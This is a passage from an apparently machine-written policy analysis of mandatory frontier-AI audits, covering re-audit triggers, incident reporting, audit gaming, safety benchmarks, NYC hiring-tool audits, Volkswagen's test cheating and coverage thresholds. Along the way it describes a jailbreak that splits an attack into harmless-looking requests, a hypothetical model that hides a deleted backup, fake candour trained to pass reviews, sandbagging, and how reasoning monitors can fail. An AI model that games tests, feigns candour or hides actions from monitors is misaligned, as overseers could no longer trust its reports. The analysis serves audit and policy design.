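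OpenAI's blueprint calls for clear thresholds for re-evaluation but doesn't propose any. Anthropic's framework has a useful test for when a developer would have to publish a new system card. The duty would apply if a model were materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones in a dangerous area, or if it had materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. Applied to audits, the test would require a new audit if a retrained Harrier were much better at hacking, or if Calder loosened the filter to please customers. A faster version with the same abilities and safeguards could be released without one.

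When a change invalidates a favourable finding, the FRONTIER Act requires an extra report, in which the assessor would have to state whether the problem poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An assessor that found such a risk in Harrier would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who could then consider an emergency order. For anything less urgent, Calder would have seven days to describe its corrections and the assessor another seven to judge them, but Harrier could stay on the market throughout.

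New information can also overturn a clearance even if the model has not changed. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", while Anthropic's framework would allow 15 days. Fifteen days is too long when people may already be exploiting the fault.

Both lists of reportable incidents cover stolen weights, catastrophic harm, some kinds of loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer, but neither mentions jailbreaks. The bypass that led to Fable 5 being taken off the market would apparently not have counted, because nobody had stolen the weights or suffered harm. Officials heard about it only because a report by Amazon's researchers reached them.

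Developers could not sensibly report every jailbreak, since people find minor ones all the time. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that could help to separate minor jailbreaks from serious ones. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Fable 5 jailbreak would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things.

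The trick that beat Harrier's filter, splitting an attack into a dozen harmless-looking requests, could score much higher. It might work for many kinds of attack, and anyone could copy it once a hacker had posted the instructions online. Under either list, Calder could learn of such a post and not have to file an incident report until an attacker had used the trick to cause a catastrophe. A release law should therefore make developers report serious jailbreaks within days and let the auditor score them, since the auditor has less reason to play them down.

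## Whether passing rewards good design or good presentation

To get Harrier cleared on time, Calder could fix the filter, lock down the backup copy of the weights and train Harrier to leave customers' backups alone. It could instead hire better writers for its safety case and train Harrier on tests that resemble the auditor's. If the second approach costs less and is just as likely to pass the audit, mandatory audits will improve the paperwork but leave the models much the same.

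### The argument that audits favour better design

If clearance depends on evidence, a developer with a safer model should pass the audit more easily. The model fails fewer tests, the auditor can see what it did and why, and the review ends sooner with fewer conditions. Rivals with worse models spend weeks on corrections. Developers would therefore design for safety from the beginning, because that would cost less than repairing a finished model.

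The argument depends on four premises:

1. Passing is worth money to the developer.
2. The auditor's tests measure safety, and not something else that also raises the score.
3. Making a model safer is a better way to pass than making it look safer.
4. Safer models are usually easier to check as well.

Passing an audit doesn't yet bring a company much benefit under American law, because no audit can block a release. That could change even if audits never gain that power. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed how insurers, government buyers and investors could push companies into being audited. If an insurer charged Calder $10 million less after a good audit, Calder would have a reason to want one.

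### What each choice is worth to Calder

Suppose an on-time release is worth $100 million to Calder, and Harrier has a 60% chance of passing as it is. Real improvements would cost $20 million and raise the chance to 90%. Better presentation would cost only $5 million. A weak audit would let it raise the chance to 85%, while a strong one would let it reach only 65%. In each case:

net gain = value of on-time release × increase in the chance of passing − cost

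| Choice | Cost | Chance of passing | Expected value after cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $0 | 60% | $60 million | – |
| Improve Harrier | $20 million | 90% | $70 million | $10 million |
| Improve presentation, weak audit | $5 million | 85% | $80 million | $20 million |
| Improve presentation, strong audit | $5 million | 65% | $60 million | $0 |

With the weak audit, Calder gains twice as much from presentation as from making Harrier safer. An audit can make improvement the better choice even if presentation still helps somewhat. It only has to keep presentation from raising the chance of passing to 75%, at which point both choices would leave Calder with $70 million.

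The result also depends on how much an on-time release is worth. At $1 billion, improvement would gain Calder more than presentation even with the weak audit ($280 million against $245 million). But presentation would now gain $45 million with the strong audit too. Calder could also do both. After improving Harrier, it would still profit from presentation that raised its chance of passing by more than half a percentage point. Auditors should therefore expect very valuable models to be well presented whether or not they are good.

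The calculation counts passing the audit as Calder's only gain from a safer model. If the improvements also prevented accidents that would have cost Calder an average of $15 million, they would be worth $25 million, and Calder would do better to spend on them than on presentation, even with the weak audit. Making developers pay for accidents can therefore give them some of the incentive to improve safety that an audit is meant to provide.

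### Safety tests that track general ability

An audit can't reward better design if its scores go up whenever a model gets more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this happens. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on general tests, such as mathematics and medical knowledge, into a single capability score. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on various safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other.

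| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
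| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks, though not all, closely track capability. Where they do, a developer could report progress on safety by training a bigger model. More capable models did worse on the sycophancy test, so a capable model's good score there must come from something other than its general ability.

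Even the choice of formula can affect which model an audit favours. Suppose Harrier's auditor wants to know whether the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Across the language models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy, while another, RMS calibration error, had a correlation of 20.1%. An auditor who compared models by Brier score would mostly be rewarding accuracy.

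These models are old, and few of the benchmarks test for the catastrophic risks that American lawmakers have in mind. A score that correlates highly with ability can still be meaningful, since a model that gives more accurate medical answers will hurt fewer patients. But greater ability can also make a model more useful to an attacker.

Auditors can allow for the effect of ability on scores by comparing each model with others of similar ability. Suppose a model called Harrier scores 82 on a truthfulness test, and models of similar ability average 80. A smaller rival scores 78, but models of its ability average 70. The rival is probably better designed, because it beats its average by 8 points and Harrier beats its own by only 2. A release decision should also depend on the absolute level of risk, because a model can be unusually safe for its ability and still be too dangerous to release.

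### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires audits but sets no pass mark. It covers employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Every year, an independent auditor must calculate how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

The main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a problem. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

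*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices from only 13. It could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software counts as a covered tool.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. An employer could publish such a result and keep using the tool.

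Some of the audits contained almost no information about the tool. If an employer doesn't have enough real data, the law lets the auditor use test data. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, and random scores will usually look fair whether or not the real tool is fair.

A more common problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those people out of the ratios. Suppose the tool in the example also judged 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 45 of 150 women, and the ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits of this kind and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios would have been below 0.8. When they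 assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

The formula for tools that score candidates compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this cannot reliably detect bias. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the top 20 scores all belong to men. The ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity, yet an employer who interviews only the top 20 will see no women.

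Companies still presented the results as good news. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone. In *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), auditors said they had trouble getting data and worried that the vague rules would let bad actors pick favourable figures.

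Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation. Still, Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using the tools altogether, which may have protected some applicants but did not improve the tools.

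A regulator overseeing five AI developers would notice a missing report much more easily than a city overseeing thousands of employers. But having fewer companies wouldn't by itself improve the auditors' calculations. If ARI is right about Illinois's audit law, a frontier developer there could also publish a poor result and carry on.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

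The fraud lasted for years because the official test followed a fixed routine that every manufacturer knew. It came to light after researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The results, published in 2014, showed two Volkswagens far over the emissions limit and a BMW mostly within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and updated the software, but the cars still did badly when California's regulator tested them again. The company admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not certify its 2016 models.

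Unfamiliar tests exposed the fault, and Volkswagen confessed because it needed approval to sell new cars. It later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

Brundage uses the term "Volkswagen problem" for the task of making AI evaluations proof against deception. The comparison is a good one, but Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, whereas an AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it to. A large fine would discourage Calder from cheating deliberately, but Calder also has to look for cheating it never intended.

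### Have safety frameworks changed conduct or only documents?

Frameworks do seem to have affected what companies did in some cases. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it turned on the safeguards matching the "High" level for hacking in its framework. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September is a stronger example, because the company gave up a product.

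The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of ignoring another part of its framework in the same February release. It claimed that the "High" rating should have triggered extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging work. OpenAI replied that it needed those only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. In July, experts told Fortune they doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented the same kind of safeguard for its internal use of models. A compliance auditor would have had to decide what the framework meant before deciding whether OpenAI had followed it.

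xAI's case was simpler. In August 2025 the company published a rule that it would release a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported the breach from the company's own documents. xAI's justification was that the model was for coding, so the result didn't currently raise serious concerns.

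*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* is by Gallagher, a critic of the companies who writes for the Midas Project. She notes that xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49% on MASK, just inside the limit. (She calls this an honesty rate, apparently a slip for dishonesty.) The lower score may reflect a real improvement, or training aimed at that test. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. If so, xAI could have met its limit without making a catastrophe less likely.

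Gallagher also describes how Google updated a version of Gemini 3 called Deep Think. The updated version scored 84.6% on one reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but a spokesperson at first said the evaluations of the older model applied. The company later said it had done more. Calling a large change a new mode of an old model is an easy way to avoid a review, so a law should base the duty to test on what a model can do, whatever its developer calls it.

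Strict rules can also discourage developers from looking for danger. Under Anthropic's old policy, a model that reached certain levels of ability would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions because of it. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026, arguing that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. An outside auditor that does its own tests would reduce the pressure Karnofsky described, because the company would no longer decide alone whether a model had reached those levels.

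California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy it, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. She thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied, because the document was designed to be easy to comply with.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence on the documents themselves, comparing successive versions of the developers' frameworks. Eight of the revisions came with some account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, and for 64% of them the developer's account did not make clear what had happened to the commitment, though in about half of those cases it mentioned the general kind of commitment involved.

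Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them, leaving 70% of weakenings unclear compared with 52% of strengthenings. Developers also added 173 new commitments, which Zhu counted separately. If these are included, weakenings make up a little under half of all changes.

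SB 53 makes developers justify material changes, but this doesn't seem to have made revisions clearer. The share of unclear changes was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. Zhu also relied on AI models for much of the classification, and no second person checked it independently. The study covers only documents, so it can't show whether a company that weakened a promise also became less careful.

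Nobody yet knows whether mandatory audits lead to better-designed frontier models. No American law has made a developer undergo one, so there has been nothing to measure. The closest evidence is indirect, such as the fall in pollution after Gujarat changed how it appointed and paid its auditors. OpenAI's voluntary review in the summer of 2026 found flaws in its monitoring that the company says it has fixed, which suggests that audits can at least improve the safeguards around a model.

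### Rewarding models that are easy to check

A regulator could directly reward developers for building models that outsiders can understand. The reward could be less testing, a faster review or lighter conditions, but each of these carries a risk.

An auditor might accept 300 clean runs from Harrier instead of 3,000 because its written reasoning usually reveals what it is about to do. By the 3/*n* rule, the shorter test rules out only failure rates above 1 in 100, rather than 1 in 1,000. The auditor would have to rely on Harrier's reasoning to reveal rarer failures, and it would not help with a failure that Harrier never writes about.

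A faster review could be worth millions of dollars, so developers would have a strong reason to fake the behaviour that earns it. Calder could train Harrier to sound candid by admitting small things in every session, such as being unsure about a variable name or putting a comment in the wrong place. Harrier might still not mention that it had deleted a backup, and an auditor who counted admissions would give it an excellent score.

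Lighter conditions might let Calder sell Harrier to everybody instead of 200 vetted firms, on the grounds that Calder's monitor can read Harrier's reasoning and stop a bad action in time. The monitor protects people only where it is running. That protection also depends on the next version being as easy to monitor, and GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it. The original conditions should return automatically with each major update until someone has tested the new version.

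Rewards for explainability could also penalise a safe model because it is hard to read. Suppose Harrier tries something forbidden in one of every 10,000 sessions, and its monitor catches half of the attempts. A rival's model tries it in one of every 1,000 sessions, and its monitor catches 90%. Over a million sessions, 50 of Harrier's attempts and 100 of the rival model's would go undetected. Harrier is safer, but a reward for readable reasoning would go to the rival. The regulator still has some reason to prefer the rival's model, because it can be more confident about that model's true rate of attempts. It is hard to be sure that Harrier makes only 100 attempts when its monitor misses half of them.

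It would be better to reward developers for correctly predicting how their models will behave. Before the audit, Calder would predict what Harrier would do in 500 situations that the auditor had written and Harrier had never encountered. If the predictions were accurate enough, Harrier would get a faster review. Calder could base its predictions on Harrier's explanations, internal activity or anything else, but explanations that sounded candid would help only if they made the predictions more accurate.

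The auditor should give credit only for predictions that are more accurate than always guessing the model's usual behaviour. If Harrier asks permission before deleting files in 95% of cases, Calder could predict that it always asks and be right 95% of the time, without identifying any of the cases in which it doesn't. A dangerous model can also be very predictable, so the reward should be available only to models that have met the basic safety standard.

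### Making presentation pay less

The table below shows how four measures might change Calder's choice under the weak audit. The effects are invented, and each row applies one measure alone.

| Measure | Assumed effect | Net gain from improving Harrier | Net gain from presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $10 million | $20 million |
| Undisclosed tests | The chance of passing falls to 88% with improvement and 70% with presentation | $8 million | $5 million |
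| Checks after release | They expose half of the extra passes won by presentation, and Calder loses the full $100 million each time | $10 million | $7.5 million |
| Faster review for accurate predictions | Worth $15 million on average, and only the improved model earns it | $25 million | $20 million |
| Penalty for false safety claims | A 20% chance of paying $60 million if Calder relies on presentation | $10 million | $8 million |

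Undisclosed tests are expensive because the auditor can't safely reuse the same questions many times. They can also seem unfair because Calder may fail a test it had no chance to prepare for. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming, but they also want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible where possible. A regulator could partly meet both aims by publishing the dangers it tests for and the results it requires, keeping the questions secret, and releasing old questions once it has replaced them. Local Law 144's auditors could have done this by running a shared set of secret job applications through every tool.

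Checks after release are harder to fool, because a model can't easily tell an auditor from its other users. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring of how a model behaves in use, and that audit findings expire once their assumptions no longer hold. But monitoring may require someone to read customers' private conversations, and it may find a problem only after the harm has happened. Americans had been driving Volkswagen's cars for years before anyone discovered the fraud.

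Rewarding accurate predictions requires the auditor to write hundreds of new situations for every model. It also favours cautious models, because a model that refuses anything unusual is the easiest to predict. A coding assistant that behaved like that would not be much use, so the auditor should also measure how many ordinary tasks Harrier completes.

Penalties cost the government little to enact, but they have to be large. If Calder has a 20% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $50 million to make improvement the better choice. SB 53 bans misleading statements about compliance, but its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would take only $200,000 off Calder's expected gain. A legislature could reach a much higher total by counting each day as a separate violation. The penalty should apply to false claims and never to the discovery of a danger, because that would give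 companies another reason not to look for dangers.

Companies could also respond to large penalties by making vaguer claims. Google DeepMind's framework once described a danger level as AI speeding up research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. Zhu found that a later version dropped both the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". An auditor could have disproved a false claim about the first version but would struggle to disprove one about the second. A law with penalties for false claims should therefore also list the specific figures that developers must report. Zhu suggests requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether the change made it stronger or weaker. This would take little work, since the people revising the framework already know what they changed.

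## Who is covered, what compliance costs, and whether incumbents gain

Secret tests, return visits and monitoring after release make an audit harder to fool but more expensive. If a law required such audits of everyone who builds AI models, a start-up with a harmless model could run out of money proving it was safe. Legislators therefore exempt most developers. Their choice of whom to exempt determines which dangerous models go unaudited and whether the leading companies gain an advantage over those trying to catch up.

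### Computing power, money and capability

Under most of these laws, the first test of whether a model is covered is the computing power used to train it, measured in calculations, or operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), and the FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold. Developers can estimate a model's total before training begins, so they know early whether the law applies.

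The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth as many, and the law would not cover the new model. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which takes much less computing.

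Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the 10²⁶ figure but never lower it. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency, which would usually be a reason to lower the figure. King, who supports the bill, wants Congress to allow changes in both directions.

Revenue shows whether a company can afford an audit, but a laboratory can build a very capable model before it has anything to sell. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, illustrates the problem. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost over $100 million and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. On a literal reading, a model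 released in March, however dangerous, would not be covered until the following January.

A spending threshold covers laboratories that have no customers. But the FRONTIER Act counts spending on security and evaluation as AI spending. A developer that had spent $980 million over three years could cross the $1 billion threshold by spending another $25 million to protect its model weights. Congress should exclude safety spending from the total.

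Company value is an even worse measure. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold a renewable federal charter, and Congress would have to approve the charters of those valued at $1 billion or more. Investors can value a start-up at $1 billion because of its founders' reputations. That start-up would then need Congress's approval to stay in business, while its larger rivals could afford far more lobbyists.

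A capability threshold depends directly on what a model can do. King suggests that the law should also cover a model that scores high enough on any of several benchmarks, which the Department of Commerce would choose and update. This would cover a capable model that used little computing. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it, and a developer that wants to stay exempt has a reason to test it poorly. A model might also underperform on purpose, which auditors in UK AISI's game struggled to detect.

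A sensible compromise would be to use a fairly low threshold of computing power as an easy first screen and give models above it a short government test. Only those that did well on dangerous tasks would then need a full audit.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal

The monetary figures in the FRONTIER Act are three-year totals, while those in Anthropic's framework cover a single year, so they are easy to misread.

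| | FRONTIER Act, "large" | FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵ |
| Revenue | More than $50 million in 36 months | More than $5 billion in 36 months | More than $500 million a year |
| Which revenue counts | All of it | All of it | Only revenue from AI |
| AI spending | At least $1 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion in 36 months | More than $1 billion a year |
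| Must a developer meet both money tests? | Yes | Yes | No, either is enough |
| Average per year | $17 million and $333 million | $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion | $500 million or $1 billion |

The training-compute threshold in Anthropic's proposal is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but a developer with little revenue would have to spend about three times as much a year to be covered. Every developer in the proposal's one main tier would have to engage an independent evaluator, whereas the FRONTIER Act reserves adequacy assessments for very large developers.

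The Act's lowest tier covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. The June draft included a revenue threshold for frontier developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill has none. Even a developer with no revenue would have these duties, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order against it.

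The Act counts the money of a developer's affiliates along with its own, which makes it harder for a company to avoid coverage by splitting itself up. But it defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary", so a parent that owns a laboratory directly could argue that the laboratory is not its affiliate. A court might reject that argument, but Congress could settle the question by adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary".

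### Three developers and one conjunction

An example with three hypothetical developers shows how much the wording matters. Their models are equally good at hacking. Calder is the established company. Marlow is a research laboratory with rich investors and hardly any customers. Pell sells a popular coding tool and has found an unusually efficient way to train it.

| | Calder | Marlow | Pell |
|---|---|---|---|
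| Training operations | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Revenue, last 36 months | $9 billion | $20 million | $1.1 billion |
| AI spending, last 36 months | $12 billion | $3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| AI revenue, latest year | $5 billion | $15 million | $600 million |
| AI spending, latest year | $6 billion | $1.6 billion | $500 million |
| **FRONTIER Act as written** | Adequacy assessment and compliance audit | Reports only | Not covered |
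| **FRONTIER Act with "or" in both tiers** | The same | Compliance audit | Not covered |
| **Anthropic's proposal** | Independent evaluation | Independent evaluation | Independent evaluation |

Marlow has spent $3 billion, well above the $1 billion needed to count as large, but it avoids an audit because its revenue is below $50 million. It could even stay exempt on purpose by giving its model away. King noticed this gap and proposed that a developer count as very large if it passes either the revenue or the spending test, but he left the large tier unchanged. The spending test for very large developers is $10 billion, so Marlow would still escape an audit unless Congress also changed the large tier.

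If "or" replaced "and", a start-up that had trained one model above 10²⁶ operations would need a yearly audit as soon as it earned more than $50 million in three years, even if its spending was modest, so the revenue threshold would have to be much higher. Using spending alone would be simpler, because any company that has spent $1 billion on AI can pay for an audit even if it has no customers.

Pell is below the Act's computing threshold, so changing the money tests would not bring it under the Act. Only a lower computing threshold or a capability test would do that.

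### What compliance costs

The most relevant estimates, from Brundage and colleagues, range from $300,000 for a limited audit to several million dollars a year for the deepest. Even if those are too low and an audit costs $10 million, it would be a small expense for the biggest companies.

| Yearly AI budget | A $1 million audit | A $10 million audit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.01% | 0.1% |
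| $3.3 billion (average at the "very large" line) | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 1% |
| $333 million (average at the "large" line) | 0.3% | 3% |
| $50 million | 2% | 20% |

A fixed fee hurts small companies most. But the FRONTIER Act would not require an audit of a developer that steadily spends $50 million a year, because it would spend only $150 million in three years. Among the companies that would need an audit, even a $10 million one would take about 3% of the smallest budget.

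Other published figures measure different things. In *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked chatbots to estimate the work needed to comply with an early version of New York's RAISE Act. They estimated that the first year would take roughly one full-time employee. Asking chatbots is a weak way to make an estimate, and the final version of the law doesn't require an audit.

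The European Commission estimated in 2021 that its AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that outside verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500. These figures are for products such as hiring software and don't cover the duties the EU later added for frontier developers.

The largest figure in the American debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, which estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and doesn't measure compliance costs, so it can't be used to work out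 what an audit would cost Calder.

None of this includes the cost of fixing what the auditor finds, which could be far larger than the fee. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors, which gives some idea of the scale. Such a cost grows with a company's use of AI, so it takes a similar share of small and large budgets. The cost of designing the monitor favours big companies, since they can spread it over more work.

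### How established companies could gain

Even if Marlow could easily pay the fee, delay might hurt it more than it would hurt Calder. If each had to wait three months to release a new model, Calder could keep selling the old version of Harrier. Marlow has nothing else to sell. At its current rate, it would spend $400 million during the wait, and its investors might lose patience.

The FRONTIER Act would not normally cause such a delay, because it does not require an audit before release. A release gate would cause one, and an emergency order could. A 45-day provisional order would cost Marlow about $200 million. amuse on X, an opinion newsletter that supports national AI rules, warns that a small developer might not survive an order to stop work, because its investors and engineers could leave before the case ended.

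A shortage of assessors could give incumbents another advantage. Suppose there are three licensed assessors, each able to take two clients. Five very large developers take five of the six places, and two growing companies compete for the last one. Developers that qualify when the system starts would have a year to find an assessor, but one that qualifies later would have only 90 days. After that it could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Calder and its rivals may also have worked with the assessors for years.

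A company that qualifies as very large has earned more than $5 billion in three years, so it should be able to afford compliance. The effect on smaller companies would be indirect. Compliance auditors don't need a licence, but they need access to people who understand the safety of frontier models. If the biggest developers' assessors hire most of those people, other companies will pay more or wait longer for that expertise.

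Influence over the standard could matter most, because it can shut out even a well-funded rival. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to explain how its framework incorporates "widely-accepted" industry practices, which the longest-established companies have done the most to shape. Suppose the accepted practice is to run a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, and Marlow instead builds a model that reasons without words and controls it by strictly limiting what it can do. This approach might be safer, but Marlow would have to persuade an assessor whose whole method was developed for models like Harrier.

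### Evidence from other industries

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is a warning that regulation can help incumbents. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the technology suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, before and after enforcement began in May 2018. A week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for visitors in the EU had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Google and Facebook increased their relative shares.

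Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. The GDPR applies to companies of almost any size, so an AI law with high thresholds should place a much smaller direct burden on small ones. However, the websites decided which suppliers to drop, and a hospital choosing an AI model might likewise prefer Calder, which has passed an audit, to a smaller company that never needed one. The smaller company would then lose the sale even though its exemption had saved it the audit fee.

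Companies already need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration before they can sell high-risk medical devices. In *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to bring a new kind of device to market waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than later entrants. She estimated that the delay added at least 7% to the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to be first to market.

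This evidence applies only to a release gate, and it doesn't suggest that a gate would always favour incumbents. The largest AI companies are usually the first to reach a new level of ability, so they would face the longest reviews, and followers would benefit from a more experienced regulator. A small company with a new kind of model would suffer as the device pioneers did. Stern also found that the wait depended little on how novel the technology was and became much shorter once the regulator published objective guidelines. An AI regulator could probably help newcomers more by writing a clear standard than by exempting them.

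The closest comparison is with company accounts, where audits are compulsory and there is a size threshold. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires American public companies to have their financial controls assessed, but companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million could delay this. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), Peter Iliev compared companies on either side of that threshold. He found that compliance roughly doubled audit fees and made companies report their earnings more cautiously, as Congress intended, but on balance reduced the market value of small companies.

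That result shows that an audit can work and still cost a small company's shareholders more than they gain from it. But an AI audit would mainly benefit the people a dangerous model might harm, and the developer's share price doesn't reflect their gains, so the result doesn't settle whether such an audit is worthwhile. The companies also differ greatly in size, and an audit that hurts a company worth $75 million might barely affect one that has spent $1 billion on AI.

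### Companies just below a threshold

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found signs that some companies stayed below the $75 million line to remain exempt. They invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders.

An AI developer near the $1 billion line would have a weaker reason to do this. It spends about $333 million a year, so it would be foolish to severely damage its research to avoid the cost of a $10 million audit. It is more likely to adjust its accounts, for example by renting finished models from another company instead of developing them, or by arguing that some of its spending is unrelated to AI.

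Developers would be more tempted to stay below the threshold for very large developers if an assessor's opinion could force them to change their models. Representative Trahan's outline of 19 November would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, Broadband Breakfast reports. If such an order could cost $500 million, a developer might go to considerable trouble to stay below the threshold. The full text of her revised bill had not appeared by the end of November.

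Companies below the threshold also need rules for when they cross it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the totals are checked every month, and a developer that newly qualifies as large would have 90 days to write a framework and hire an auditor, unless the Act was less than nine months old. A company that had never kept the necessary records might have to reconstruct them. It would be better to warn developers at 75% of the threshold and have them start keeping test logs then, which would cost them very little.

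### The charge of regulatory capture

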